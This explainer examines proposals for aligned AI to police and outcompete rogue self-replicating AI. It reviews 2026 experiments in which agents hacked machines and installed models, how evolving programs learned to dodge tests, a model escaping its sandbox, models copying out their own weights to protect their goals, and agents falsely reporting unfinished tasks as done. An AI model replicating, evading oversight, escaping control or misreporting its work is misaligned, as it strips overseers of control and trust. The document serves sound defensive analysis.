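# Using aligned AI to police and outcompete rogue self-replicating AI

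## What is the proposal to have aligned AI police rogue AI?

Some researchers expect that AI systems will one day copy themselves from computer to computer outside anyone's control. One proposed defence is a much larger population of AI systems under human control. These would find the rogue copies, cut off their computing power and money, and shut them down. They would also do so much of the world's paid work, at such low prices, that rogue systems would struggle to earn money. An earlier version of the idea, from the 1980s, was meant to stop microscopic self-copying machines, and IBM's antivirus laboratory worked on another in the 1990s.

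An AI model consists of a large file of numbers, called weights, and the software that runs it on specialised chips. An AI agent is a model with tools that let it type commands, open accounts, and write and run programs. An agent can, in effect, reproduce by renting or breaking into another machine, copying its weights there and starting up the copy.

### Terms

An *aligned AI* reliably acts as its legitimate principals (the people or bodies with the right to instruct it) intend, and accepts correction from them. A *rogue AI* runs outside the control of any person or body entitled to direct it. *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, uses a definition based on harm instead, calling an autonomous system potentially rogue if it could behave in ways catastrophic for a large fraction of humanity. Under the definition based on control, a forgotten agent that rents a server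 and hurts nobody is rogue, but a military AI doing terrible things on its government's orders is not. A defence aimed at loss of control would therefore not target the military AI.

A *replicator* makes working copies of itself, which can copy themselves in turn. According to the risk report *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), a complete copy includes the weights, the application code and the supporting software, all set up on other machines without human supervision. A *lineage* is a replicator and all the copies and altered versions descended from it. Defenders have to deal with the whole lineage, because deleting one copy leaves the others running. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) says there is "no single off switch" once an agent has left its original machines and begun to spread. This is true whether a person released the agent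 on purpose or it left on its own initiative.

A lineage can begin without an escape. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for organisations whose agents deal with other organisations' agents, describes copies that a company believes it has decommissioned but that keep running as a "shadow population", using up resources without oversight. The company can cap the number of copies and their total spending beforehand, but once the population is loose, no party has the authority to enforce a shutdown everywhere it runs. The proposal would give that role to *enforcer AI*, aligned systems that would find, cut off or shut down rogue ones. They would be backed by an *aligned coalition* of the people, firms, states and aligned AI systems that hold most resources and oppose rogue AI.

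### Why selection favours copies that spread and hide

A rogue AI's descendants can become good at spreading even if nobody designed it to spread, because natural selection does not depend on biology. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) applies Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection to AI: individuals vary, later versions resemble earlier ones, and some variants propagate faster than others. Where all three hold, the faster variants take over. Suppose 1 running copy in 100 has a quirk, such as disguising its network traffic, that leaves it with 10 per cent more surviving copies per generation than the rest. After 50 generations, more than half the population has the quirk, whether or not the designers wanted it. A copy that stops when told to, or spends its earnings on its users instead of on more servers, leaves fewer descendants, and pursuing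 rogue AIs removes the easily caught copies first. Hendrycks stresses that none of this requires selfish intent.

Variation is the condition most open to doubt. Bacteria mutate as they reproduce, but a digital copy can be exact, and a lineage of identical files does not evolve. Differences would have to come from retraining, edited instructions or the notes an agent accumulates as it works. Differences may also spread between agents without any agent being copied. In *Interactive Alignment*, the economist Sylvain Chassang (2026) discusses a 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in which some agents drew others in. Chassang interprets accounts of the attack as ideas passing from agent to agent, and finds no official report that the agents made full copies of themselves.

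Where programs do vary, trying to remove some of them can shape what evolves. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of anecdotes from researchers who breed programs by artificial evolution, describes how a researcher named Ofria tried to stop a population of digital organisms from evolving to copy themselves faster. Each time a mutation occurred, the system paused, measured the mutant's copying rate in an isolated test environment, and deleted the mutant if it copied faster than its parent. Copying rates held steady for a while and then began to rise again, because the organisms had evolved to recognise the test inputs and stop copying whenever they encountered them.

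Ofria then made the test inputs look like those of the normal environment. That helped, but the organisms evolved to sometimes skip the tasks that sped up their copying. An organism that did a task on half of its runs had an even chance of passing the test undetected. He finally succeeded by tracking copying rates along each lineage in the live population and immediately deleting any organism that would have outpaced its ancestors. These tiny programs had evolved to evade the tests without any awareness of being hunted. An enforcer that removes only what its detectors catch selects for whatever they miss.

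### Policing and outcompeting

Enforcer AI would detect rogue copies, starve them of resources and shut them down. It would look for copies in places such as cloud accounts and hijacked machines, or by tracing odd patterns of payment. To starve them, cloud companies would close accounts, banks would freeze funds, and software makers would fix the security holes that copies spread through. Shutting them down means stopping the running copies and deleting the stored ones faster than the survivors can replace them. Starving can work even on copies that nobody has located, because a fixed hole is closed to all of them, but shutting down a copy requires knowing where it is. The main reason to use AI is speed and volume, since human investigators cannot watch millions of machines around the clock.

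Aligned AI would also compete with rogue AI economically. A rogue lineage that doesn't steal its chips has to earn the money for them, perhaps by selling software work under a false name. Aligned AI that does the same work better or more cheaply takes away its customers and also pushes up the rent on chips. In *Import AI 467*, Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, reports the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's estimate that if one high-end chip could run the equal of a human software engineer, it should rent for over $250,000 a year, 15 times the market price at the time. As Clark relays the argument, low-value uses of computing would then drop out of the market. A rogue lineage that earned less per chip than the best legal AI would drop out too. But the higher price would also make every stolen chip 15 times as valuable to the thief, so it would hurt rogue AI that pays for its chips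 and help rogue AI that steals them. Patel also expects the high price to be temporary.

Policing removes rogue copies, while outcompeting them means occupying their niche, the resources and conditions a population lives on, so that even undiscovered copies run short. Thickly sown grass keeps weeds from getting light in the same way. Policing fails against copies that hide well, and outcompeting fails against copies that steal the resources they need. Outcompeting can also fail if aligned systems have a high *alignment tax*, meaning the speed, money or capability a system gives up to be and stay aligned.

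Chassang built a toy economy in which AI agents grow hops or barley, must trade with each other to make beer, and then divide the beer between humans and the expansion of their own farms. Beer given to humans does not contribute to growth. A simple altruistic constitution told some agents to return at least half the beer and led them to trade with anyone. These agents disappeared rapidly as selfish variants took over. Populations that refused to trade with non-sharers lasted longer but also eventually collapsed. The agents that did best, which Chassang calls pragmatic norm enforcers, share beer and exclude non-sharers only while they form a large enough majority.

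In that economy, well-behaved agents lost when they competed directly with selfish ones, but a boycott helped. A boycott falls between policing and outcompeting, because nobody shuts the selfish agents down but they can't find partners. A tax of half of all output is steep, and agents under a lighter one would lose ground more slowly. The larger worry is that the boycott relies on two assumptions that favour the defenders, that every agent can read its partner's constitution before trading and that no agent can make beer alone. A rogue AI can get around the boycott by lying about what it is or taking what it needs.

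### Where the idea comes from

In *Engines of Creation*, K. Eric Drexler (1986) imagined molecular machines that could build copies of themselves from ordinary matter, and feared that some would spread through the living world faster than anyone could stop them. Because barriers are little use against something microscopic and mobile, he proposed an "active shield", a standing population of defensive nanomachines that would seek out and destroy dangerous replicators much as white blood cells deal with bacteria. Neither kind of machine existed at the time. The shield had to be in place before the threat appeared, so the careful side had to develop the technology first. Its builders would also have to rehearse against attacks a clever enemy could design.

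At IBM, Jeffrey Kephart used a similar idea to engineer a defense against real computer viruses. Self-replicating programs could spread faster than people could respond to them. *A Biologically Inspired Immune System for Computers* reported about 2,000 known DOS viruses, with two or three more appearing each day. A human expert might need hours or days to analyze one, and customers then waited for an update that typically came monthly. The Internet worm of 1988 had reached hundreds or perhaps thousands of machines in less than a day.

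Kephart's design moved the work onto the computers. When monitoring software detected suspicious activity that matched no known virus, the system tried to lure the virus into infecting decoy programs. From the infected decoys it extracted a signature, a short run of bytes common to every sample and unlikely to appear in legitimate software. IBM tested signatures against half a gigabyte of legitimate programs. The last component was the "kill signal", which Kephart described as fighting self-replication with self-replication. A machine that found itself infected would clean itself and send the signature to its neighbours. Infected neighbours would do the same, and healthy ones would keep the signature as an immunisation, so the cure would follow the virus's path.

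The kill signal was only a theoretical model in that paper, and Kephart recognized that false alarms, software bugs or deliberate sabotage could set off a wave of erroneous signals. The comparison with the body was also imperfect. An immune system can safely attack nearly anything unfamiliar, but people install new software all the time, so a computer has to treat new programs as harmless by default, and wrongly deleting a good one may do more harm than the virus. The laboratory continued its work, and Kephart et al. (1995), in *Biologically Inspired Defenses Against Computer Viruses*, predicted that intelligent agents moving through networks would help a new kind of virus spread. Two years later, Kephart, Sorkin and Swimmer (1997), in *An immune system for cyberspace*, reported a system that could develop and deploy a remedy for an unknown virus within minutes.

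*Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, a record of a 2019 online argument, shows the idea of policing viruses being extended to AI. The computer scientist Stuart Russell argued that a machine with almost any goal has a reason to resist being switched off. A machine told to fetch coffee, for example, cannot do so once it is off. Among other replies, Yann LeCun, then a leading AI researcher at Facebook, said that a second machine built solely to neutralise the first would always win if it had similar computing resources, because specialised machines always beat general ones. The neuroscientist Tony Zador suggested "protector robots". Russell called Zador's solution terrifying, and Yoshua Bengio explained the likely objection, which was that the protectors would carry weapons and could also be misaligned.

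LeCun answered that the defenders would be more like police than an army, with jurisdiction over AI systems but not humans. This doesn't really address the point, because a limit on jurisdiction binds only defenders that respect it. LeCun also gave no evidence for "every time", and the claim depends heavily on the condition about equal computing resources. *A Criminology of Machines* (2025) later took the police comparison literally, floating the idea of "policing agents" that watch other AI systems in real time and intervene when behaviour crosses a set risk threshold. It calls the idea provocative, and warns that opaque systems make abnormal behaviour hard to define and that the policing agents could become a new means of surveillance open to abuse.

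Hendrycks based the idea on the selection argument. If competition favours selfish AI, making one system safe does little good, because somebody else will build a more selfish one. Hendrycks looked for an institution that could restrain selfish systems, and found a model in what the anthropologist Christopher Boehm called a reverse dominance hierarchy. Among many apes and monkeys the strongest male rules, but humans can band together against a would-be tyrant, and weapons let the weak threaten the strong. In the "AI Leviathan", named after Thomas Hobbes's image of the state, many AI agents would delegate power to a collective in return for protection and order. With human help, they would combine against any single system that tried to take too much control. Hendrycks thought this might be the best defence against an AI that is already malicious, and urged builders to lay the technical groundwork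 early, because security worked badly when engineers had to add it to the internet later.

Hendrycks acknowledged that a Leviathan works only while no one agent is stronger than all the others combined, and that wealth and power tend to become concentrated. It may also be hard to find a weapon that works against a robust AI. The members might collude against humans, so Hendrycks wanted them to remain dependent on people, in a partnership something like that between corals and the algae inside them. But advanced AI would have little to gain from such a partnership, and the selection pressure that made the Leviathan necessary would also weaken its ties to humans. Hendrycks judged that a Leviathan replaces the danger of a single powerful agent with dangers in the system as a whole, and that this is plausibly the better risk to take.

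Two more recent versions return to immunology. In *To defend against malicious AI*, Nouri (2025) proposed that the United States build a "digital immune system" as a third pillar of policy, alongside limits on chip exports and the safeguards developers put on their own models. Defensive models would learn what normal activity looks like on a power grid or in a DNA synthesis laboratory, then flag and contain departures from it, much as banks already catch card fraud. The proposal addresses people who misuse AI, not self-copying systems. Nouri insists that the defensive models themselves must be hardened against tampering, since they would operate deep inside critical infrastructure.

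Clark's version, from August 2026, is specifically about self-replicating AI. Thirty years after Kephart, researchers had built a prototype computer worm that runs an *open-weight model* (one that anyone can download, run and change) on the machines it takes over, so no AI company can cut it off. Clark took this as a sign of an internet filling up with attacking and defending agents, some of them running on infrastructure beyond human control. Clark suggested that people may then need to release their own agents as "white blood cells" against them, but made the suggestion in passing, in a newsletter, and gave no design for it.

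### What has to be true

For the defence to work, six premises have to hold.

1. The aligned coalition holds most of the resources. LeCun's specialised defender needs at least as much computing power as its opponent, and Hendrycks's Leviathan needs more strength than any single member has.
2. That lead lasts. A large share today is no protection if rogue AI grows faster. Some writers rely here on the *strategy-stealing assumption*, the claim that whatever strategy an unaligned AI can use to gain influence, humans with equal resources can match.
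3. Defenders can find rogue AI, and can tell it apart from the enormous amount of legitimate AI running on the same kinds of machine.
4. They can remove it faster than it grows. Kephart explained the threshold with influenza: if each patient infects 0.9 others on average the strain dies out, and at 1.1 there is likely to be an epidemic.
5. All this stays true for as long as rogue AI can arise. Nobody can recall an open-weight model, so that period may have no end.
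6. The enforcers stay aligned, and accountable to people who can correct or dismiss them. If they do not, the coalition has built the best-equipped rogue AI of all.

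## Can AI systems copy themselves and survive without human help?

In laboratory tests during 2026, AI agents broke into computers, installed working AI models on them and moved on to further machines. Nobody has shown that such agents could keep spreading on the open internet, where owners patch their machines and notice intruders. How close they are to doing so matters for the defence, because enforcers would have to remove copies as fast as they multiply.

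### The four capabilities

In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, published a benchmark called *RepliBench*. According to *RepliBench*, a system needs four capabilities to replicate in the wild. It has to obtain its own weights, which for most commercial models means copying them out of a guarded server. It has to get onto other computers and start a copy there that can also replicate. It has to obtain money or computing power. And it has to keep its access to those computers and stay out of human control for long periods.

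An agent can copy itself without being able to pay for a server or stay hidden on one. Researchers at Fudan University in China reported that AI systems could already replicate, but *Have frontier AI systems surpassed the self-replicating red line*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, calls their task rather trivial. The agent mostly had to copy a running instance of itself to another file system, which took roughly 30 steps of writing code and typing commands. Language models do both well.

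RepliBench tests the four capabilities separately, using 20 families of tasks in a sealed environment, with simulated banks, shops and cloud companies where possible. The best model of 2025 scored above 50 per cent on 15 of the 20 families, and on the hardest versions of 9. The scoring was lenient, since a task counted as solved if any of ten attempts worked. This is a fair measure only if a replicator can fail unnoticed and try again, because otherwise it would be detected after its first failure.

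The models navigated cloud companies' websites easily and could send cryptocurrency. They sometimes persuaded simulated people to give them money. All of them failed an identity check like those banks use, and they struggled to get weights past realistic defences or to set up copies that would keep running. Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, who built the benchmark, concluded that the models posed no credible threat of self-replication but were improving rapidly. The scores may be a little low because some agents reported finishing tasks they hadn't started, and others refused to go on once they noticed that the setting was simulated.

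According to AISI, a model that fails these tasks probably can't replicate, while a model that passes them all may still be unable to combine them. But the first inference holds only if replication has to happen the way AISI pictured it. Guarded weights and identity checks, two of the obstacles that stopped models in 2025, don't stop a system that uses an open-weight model and runs on hijacked machines, because its weights are already public and it doesn't pay for anything. The main experiments of 2026 used this approach.

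### Copying the model or copying the personality

An AI agent can replicate without copying the model it runs on. *Personality Self-Replicators*, an essay about agents built with programs such as OpenClaw, considers replicators that copy only a personality. OpenClaw is free software that connects a language model to tools and a lasting memory, and the essay describes it as the most popular project on the code-sharing site GitHub. Such agents differ mostly in their text: a prompt containing standing instructions, and the notes each agent has built up. To reproduce, an agent copies that text to another computer, where the copy rents a model over the internet.

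A personality replicator is small enough to go unnoticed. It can run on almost any computer and doesn't need to steal weights, because the model runs in someone else's data centre. But each copy depends on an account that somebody has to pay for and that the provider can close. A replicator that carries its own weights doesn't need such an account, but it has to move gigabytes of data and find a machine powerful enough to run the model.

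The distinction also affects evolution. A personality can move from one company's model to another's, and the same prompt will produce more or less capable behaviour depending on which model runs it. A lineage of personalities would therefore vary more readily than one of identical weight files. But there is much less experimental evidence about such lineages. The three main experiments of 2026 all had agents install models on machines they had gained access to, and none tested whether an agent could support its descendants by earning money.

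### From one machine to the next

Palisade Research, a US group that studies dangerous AI capabilities, measured how often AI agents could replicate onto another computer. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, published in May 2026, tested them on isolated machines with deliberate security holes. An attempt succeeded if the agent found its own way into a machine and left a model running there, along with a copy of its prompt and supporting software. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81 per cent of attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in 33 per cent. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* gives the rates a year earlier as 6 per cent for Anthropic's models and zero for OpenAI's. Euronews' *AI models can hack computers and self-replicate onto new machines* (2026) lists several generations of both companies' models among those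 tested, starting with GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.

The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* explains that Claude and GPT have no access to their own weights, so Palisade had them install Qwen, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba, instead of copies of themselves. When Qwen models did the hacking, they did copy themselves, but they succeeded less often. A version with 122 billion parameters succeeded 6 to 19 per cent of the time. A newer one with only 27 billion, which ran on a single data-centre chip, reached 33 per cent.

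If Claude installs Qwen on a machine, Qwen has to carry out the next break-in, so the lineage's further growth would depend on Qwen's success rate. Later generations would match the 81 per cent figure only if somebody had stolen Claude's weights or open-weight models had caught up with Claude.

Palisade also built a simulator that combines the measured times and success rates. In it, Opus produced 13,000 copies in twelve hours, or about one doubling every 53 minutes. This is best read as an upper limit on speed, because the simulator assumes an unlimited supply of targets as weak as those in the test and seems to treat every copy as being as capable as Opus.

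The following month, researchers mostly from the University of Toronto reported on a worm (a program that spreads from computer to computer by itself) driven by an open-weight model small enough to run on one graphics chip. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues describe releasing it 15 times, for seven days each, into a sealed network of 33 machines. These included Linux servers, Windows computers and small connected devices, and each had a common real-world weakness.

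On average, the worm correctly identified 31.3 weaknesses, took high-level control of 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4, or 62 per cent of the network. About 74 per cent of the weaknesses it found led to control, and it copied itself to 88 per cent of the machines it controlled. Turning a known weakness into control was the hardest stage. Chains of copies averaged five generations, and the longest reached seven.

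Individual attempts may fail far more often than these averages suggest. In August, Clark put the success rate of a full attack by a prototype AI worm at about 37 per cent. At that rate, at least one of three independent attempts would succeed about 75 per cent of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, because a machine that has resisted one attack is more likely than average to resist the next, but a program can keep trying after many failures.

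The worm did not use any AI company's service. When it captured a machine with a suitable chip, it started a copy of the model there, and that copy also did the reasoning for infected devices too weak to run a model. AI companies therefore could not have stopped the worm by refusing dangerous requests or suspending an account. Removing one of the machines running the model would not have stopped it either, since others could keep working.

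Fixing security holes also does less against Guan and colleagues' worm than against older worms, because when owners close one hole, its copies can look for another. WannaCry, which infected hundreds of thousands of computers in 2017, carried a fixed set of attacks, and the fix for the flaw it used had been available for months. Guan and colleagues' worm worked out an attack for each machine. It used published security notices to exploit three weaknesses that became public only after its model's training had ended.

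Earlier evaluators had judged small models too weak for this sort of work. Guan and colleagues argue that these models could reason well enough but lacked technical knowledge, which the researchers' software supplied when needed. If they are right, testing a model on its own can miss what it would do with better software, which anyone can write after the model's release.

The experiment tested the worm only on a network where every machine had known weaknesses. The researchers also left out anything that would have helped the worm hide, partly to avoid giving criminals a better worm, so the results don't show how it would fare against people looking for it. David Lie, a University of Toronto professor who was not directly involved, told Scientific American that the work was a "wake-up call" to develop countermeasures.

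Going from one machine to about 21 in a week takes between four and five doublings, or roughly one every day and a half. Early growth must have been faster, because a network of 33 machines soon runs short of new targets. Even so, the pace is much slower than Palisade's 53 minutes.

### Doing without a data centre

Guan and colleagues' worm needed at least some machines with powerful chips. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (12 October 2026), Zhou and Freeman, two researchers at Anthropic, asked whether a replicator could run on household devices alone. They estimate that small models may be months away from doing so. They describe several separate experiments, which are easy to confuse.

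One was about hardware. The researchers bought 15 off-brand Android television boxes for about $55 each and split Gemma 4, an open-weight Google model with 26 billion parameters, among them. No single box had enough memory for the whole model, but together they ran it at 0.39 tokens per second (a token is a word or part of one). At that rate, a 500-token reply takes about 21 minutes. The researchers set up the boxes themselves, so the experiment doesn't show that a model could take them over.

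Another experiment tested installation, which is difficult because unfamiliar devices need different software and fail in different ways. A Qwen model with 9 billion parameters got a second small model working on eight of nine types of hardware. *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, reports that when an agent got stuck, a new one took over with its predecessor's notes on what had gone wrong. Over six generations, the success rate rose from 45 per cent to between 61 and 84 per cent. Letting the small model consult a much stronger one, Claude Opus 4.8, made no difference because the small model could not identify useful questions to ask.

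Those notes are relevant to whether replicators would evolve. Later generations did better with the same weights, so a lineage that passes on useful notes has inheritance and variation without retraining.

The experiment that drew headlines used eight cloud machines imitating Android devices. The researchers planted a worm on one and left it to find the others, copy its files to them, set up a working model on each and launch the new copy. With GLM-5.2, a large open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, the worm reached all eight machines in four of five trials and seven in the other. Smaller models could do many of the steps but not the whole sequence.

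The break-in was trivial. *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (Reuters, 2026) describes simplified tests with some security steps removed, and *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (Saxton, 2026) specifies that one access port required no login. Anthropic's researchers therefore treat their results as an upper bound. The tests also fell short of self-sufficient replication, much as Palisade's did, because GLM-5.2 did the reasoning but installed a different model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, on each device. In a self-sufficient lineage, the installed model would have to do the reasoning as well.

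Zhou and Freeman expect that gap to close soon. If models of up to 30 billion parameters keep improving at their historical rate, they will match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026. But GLM-5.2 succeeded after someone had left access open, and these models would have to run on slow devices. The researchers expect a lineage of such models to double only every few days. It would still be hard to eliminate because it would have no central point to switch off.

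### Objections to the experiments

Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the operating system Rocky Linux, rejected Anthropic's conclusion. As Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, he pointed out that the researchers' own software launched the agents, that the agents had instructions to spread, and that the target machines required no password. He said the experiment was "engineered to succeed" and still did not demonstrate its headline claim. Kurtzer is right that no small model replicated from start to finish. But the paper claimed only that one might soon, and the test did show that an agent could carry out the long chain of steps after the break-in.

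Palisade's work drew a similar criticism. Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* reports that O'Reilly, a security specialist, likened the test networks to "soft jelly". This is a good reason to distrust the 81 per cent as a forecast for real networks. It is a weaker reason to doubt the trend, since an improvement from 6 to 81 per cent in a year is large even on weakly defended networks.

The success rate on soft targets can still matter, because a lineage grows only if each copy leaves more than one new copy on average. Suppose a copy can try 100 machines before somebody removes it, and 2 of those are as weak as Palisade's. At a success rate of 33 per cent on those two, it leaves an average of 0.66 new copies, and the lineage dies out. A better hacker with a success rate of 81 per cent leaves 1.62, and its lineage grows, even though the network is just as well defended.

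Easily hacked devices are also common in some parts of the internet. 量子位 cites Kimwolf, an ordinary botnet (a network of hijacked devices controlled by an operator). At its peak, Kimwolf had infected more than 2 million devices, mostly cheap television boxes and routers of the kind Anthropic had in mind. A company's well-maintained servers are harder to hack, and they also tend to be where the powerful chips are.

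The size of the files is a stronger objection. At half a byte per parameter, which is about as far as people usually compress a model, the 27-billion-parameter Qwen model takes up 13.5 gigabytes and the 122-billion-parameter one takes up 61 gigabytes. Sceptics quoted by Live Science expect transfers that large to look suspicious, and an internet provider ought to notice a television box that suddenly starts sending out gigabytes. A worm can avoid sending the weights itself by having each new host download them from a public site, as Zhou and Freeman mention. The download is just as large, but it comes from an address that many legitimate users visit.

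A smaller model is easier to hide but less capable. Saxton put a 768-megabyte Google model with 1 billion parameters on the small computer that controls the lights at home, and allowed it to operate three devices. It tried to switch on a garage light that was not on the list and did not exist. One person's evening experiment is thin evidence, but a model at that level is not going to work its way through a corporate network. However, the two Qwen results suggest that the size at which a model becomes competent is falling, and nobody knows where it will stop.

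### Breaking in, breaking out and full escape

Oliver Sourbut, who co-wrote RepliBench, distinguished in October 2026 between breaking in, breaking out and full escape. An agent breaks in when it gets into someone else's computer, and breaks out when it gets past the limits of the environment where its operators run it. It fully escapes only if it keeps running beyond its operators' reach for as long as it can find machines and resources. News reports often call all three "rogue AI", which makes the evidence for full escape look stronger than it is.

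AI agents have hacked systems outside the laboratory. Nolan (2026), in *Report reveals yet more cases of OpenAI's 'rogue AI' agents hacking websites*, covers attacks on Australian government sites and the University of New Mexico, among others. In a test, according to Futurism, a preview version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos escaped its sealed environment, hacked its way to internet access and sent a message. Neither case required the agent to install itself elsewhere or find a way to pay for its own computing. Chassang found no official report of full copies in the Hugging Face attack.

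To escape fully, an AI would also need a motive of its own or a person directing it to leave. Palisade and Anthropic both instructed their agents to spread, so their results concern ability, not inclination. AISI cites other experiments in which models tried to copy out their own weights to protect their goals, and suggests that the main barrier may be capability rather than motive. The experts who spoke to Live Science worried more about criminals using agents to automate familiar kinds of hacking. Whether an AI or a criminal starts a lineage matters less for defence, because defenders would still have to hunt down one that a criminal started and then lost control of.

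Anthropic's researchers wrote in October, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator", a line quoted by Saxton. No self-sustaining lineage was known to exist in the wild by then. This is evidence against fast replicators, since one that doubled every hour would be obvious within a day or two, but it is weaker evidence against slow ones. A lineage that doubles every three days takes a month to grow from one device to a thousand, and about another month to pass the two million that Kimwolf reached. During the first month, it could be hard to notice, because it would be at most about a thousand sluggish television boxes among the millions that ordinary malware has infected.

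## How large is the aligned side's advantage in resources?

The aligned coalition's biggest advantage is in computing power. A worm that took over two million household devices would control about one part in 500,000 of the world's AI computing. A rogue lineage that used money from fraud to rent data-centre chips could control perhaps one part in 1,700, and a government that hosted it could give it more. But the coalition can't use all its chips against such a lineage, because they are already needed for other work.

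### Who owns the chips

Analysts measure AI computing power in H100 equivalents, named after a data-centre chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022. In *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*, an essay for the research group Epoch AI, Josh You (2026) estimates that the world's stock is around 20 million H100 equivalents and that it tripled during 2025.

Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent at the start of 2024, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that Google alone has about 5 million H100 equivalents, mostly in chips of its own design. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* puts China's share at around 11 per cent, measured by electrical power. These shares are approximate because Epoch AI's data does not cover every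 owner.

If the five companies joined the coalition, it would have most of the world's AI computing even without China or anyone else. But a company that owns a chip doesn't necessarily know what runs on it. Anthropic and OpenAI mostly rent their computing from cloud companies, according to Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used*, and Google's own AI laboratory can't use many of Google's chips because other firms rent them or other parts of the company need them. A rogue AI with a false name and a working payment method could rent chips too. The cloud company could cut it off at once, but would first have to realise that the customer was a rogue AI.

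### What two million hijacked devices are worth

Zhou and Freeman, the Anthropic researchers who ran a model on cheap television boxes, also estimated what an AI worm could do with as many devices as the Kimwolf botnet had at its peak, about two million. According to 量子位's account of the calculation, each group of 15 devices would run one copy of a 26-billion-parameter model, for about 133,000 copies in total. Together the copies would produce 80,000 tokens a second, about as much as 40 H100s. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models may soon copy themselves onto smart devices*, also gives the figure of 40 H100s.

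The reported speeds don't quite agree. The 15 boxes in the experiment together produced 0.39 tokens a second, so 133,000 such groups would produce about 52,000. A total of 80,000 requires 0.6 tokens a second from each group, and 量子位 doesn't explain the difference. If 40 H100s produce 80,000 tokens a second, each produces 2,000, and the lower total would make the fleet worth 26 H100s. The difference hardly matters against a world stock of 20 million.

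Even 26 may be an overestimate, because the test boxes shared one local network, while the boxes Kimwolf infected were scattered among homes around the world. Few households own 15 television boxes, so a group would usually have to span several homes. Every token has to pass through all the boxes in a group, so slower connections between them would slow the whole model down.

Patel's figures, which Clark reported, imply that an H100 rents for about $17,000 a year. Forty of them would cost less than $700,000 a year, so a moderately successful criminal could rent the fleet's computing power without hacking into anything.

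The hijacked fleet saves money mainly on rent and electricity. If each box draws 5 watts, two million of them use 10 megawatts, several hundred times what 40 H100s in a data centre need. The boxes' owners pay for this electricity, but each owner's share is at most about 44 kilowatt-hours a year, too little for most people to notice. Each newly infected device adds computing power at almost no cost to the worm.

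A fleet this weak could still do a lot of harm. At 52,000 tokens a second, it would write about 4.5 billion tokens a day, enough for 9 million fraudulent emails of 500 tokens each. The actual number would be lower because an agent uses many of its tokens on reasoning and on keeping itself running. Each copy would also write very slowly. It could run a scam that can wait overnight, but it would be far too slow to hold a live conversation or to exploit a server before someone patches it.

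### A rogue population that pays its way

In *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (November 2024), METR, an independent group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, considered a scenario in which AI agents escape human control, earn money and buy computing power to run more copies of themselves, which then earn more money. METR found no decisive barrier to such a population growing to the equivalent of thousands or even millions of human workers.

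METR's main example of income for rogue agents was business email compromise, a fraud in which criminals pose by email as a company's boss or supplier and persuade staff to send them money. It estimated that rogue agents would make hundreds of millions of dollars a year if they captured 5 per cent of that market. It also argued that they could obtain chips without legal standing. A rogue AI might, for example, buy second-hand graphics cards through an accomplice, or rent from a small hosting company that takes cryptocurrency and asks few questions.

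An income of $200 million a year would rent about 12,000 H100s at $17,000 per chip, or 300 times the hijacked fleet. At one human-level worker per chip, as in Patel's example, the population would be 12,000, well within METR's range. To reach a million on the same income, each chip would have to do the work of more than 80 people. Fraud on this scale could therefore plausibly support the lower end of METR's range, but the upper end would require much more efficient AI or much more money.

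The 5 per cent share is an assumption, and nobody has shown that agents could capture that much. They would have to compete with human criminals, who can use the same AI models. A flood of convincing emails would also prompt companies to confirm payments by telephone. Money launderers would take a cut too, and if they kept half, the lineage could afford only 6,000 chips.

Several of METR's inputs have changed since 2024, making rogue AI a smaller competitor for computing power but giving it an easier start. The world's stock of chips has grown, so 12,000 H100s made up about 0.06 per cent of it in mid-2026, down from about 0.24 per cent at the beginning of 2025. A rogue lineage no longer has to begin with the theft of a company's secret weights, because open-weight models can now break into poorly defended machines and install copies. It may not have to start by earning money either, if household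 devices can keep its first generations running.

### Money, helpers and the law

Companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year building data centres, according to Josh You, so even the rogue AIs that succeed at fraud in METR's scenario would have only about a thousandth as much to spend. They would also get less for each dollar, because anyone who knowingly dealt with them would charge extra for the risk.

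A rogue AI cannot own property, sign a contract or sue anybody in its own name. This makes business harder for it, but not impossible. A company with a human director can rent servers and open a bank account, and the director need not know who is giving the instructions. Cryptocurrency avoids part of the problem because whoever holds the secret key can spend the money, regardless of who legally owns it. But the rogue AI can't easily enforce agreements. If its director empties the bank account, or a seller takes payment for 500 chips and sends none, the AI can't go to court without drawing attention to itself. It can threaten people or hire criminals to do so, but that is expensive and creates witnesses.

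This handicap gets worse as a lineage grows. Twelve thousand H100s, with their cooling and supporting equipment, use about 8 megawatts, as much as several thousand homes. A lineage that rents its chips doesn't have to arrange the electricity itself. One that wants its own data centre has to find a building and a grid connection, and the power company will want to know who the customer is. A hijacked television box requires none of this, which is one reason why operating at small scale on slow hardware may suit rogue AI better than running a large data centre.

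The coalition's legal standing lets it get help from people who have no particular interest in AI. Police can seize a server, and a court can order a bank to freeze an account. Internet providers can quarantine infected devices, which Anthropic's researchers suggested, according to Stanciuc. A rogue AI has to deceive, pay or frighten people to get their help, and deception already worked some of the time in the RepliBench tests.

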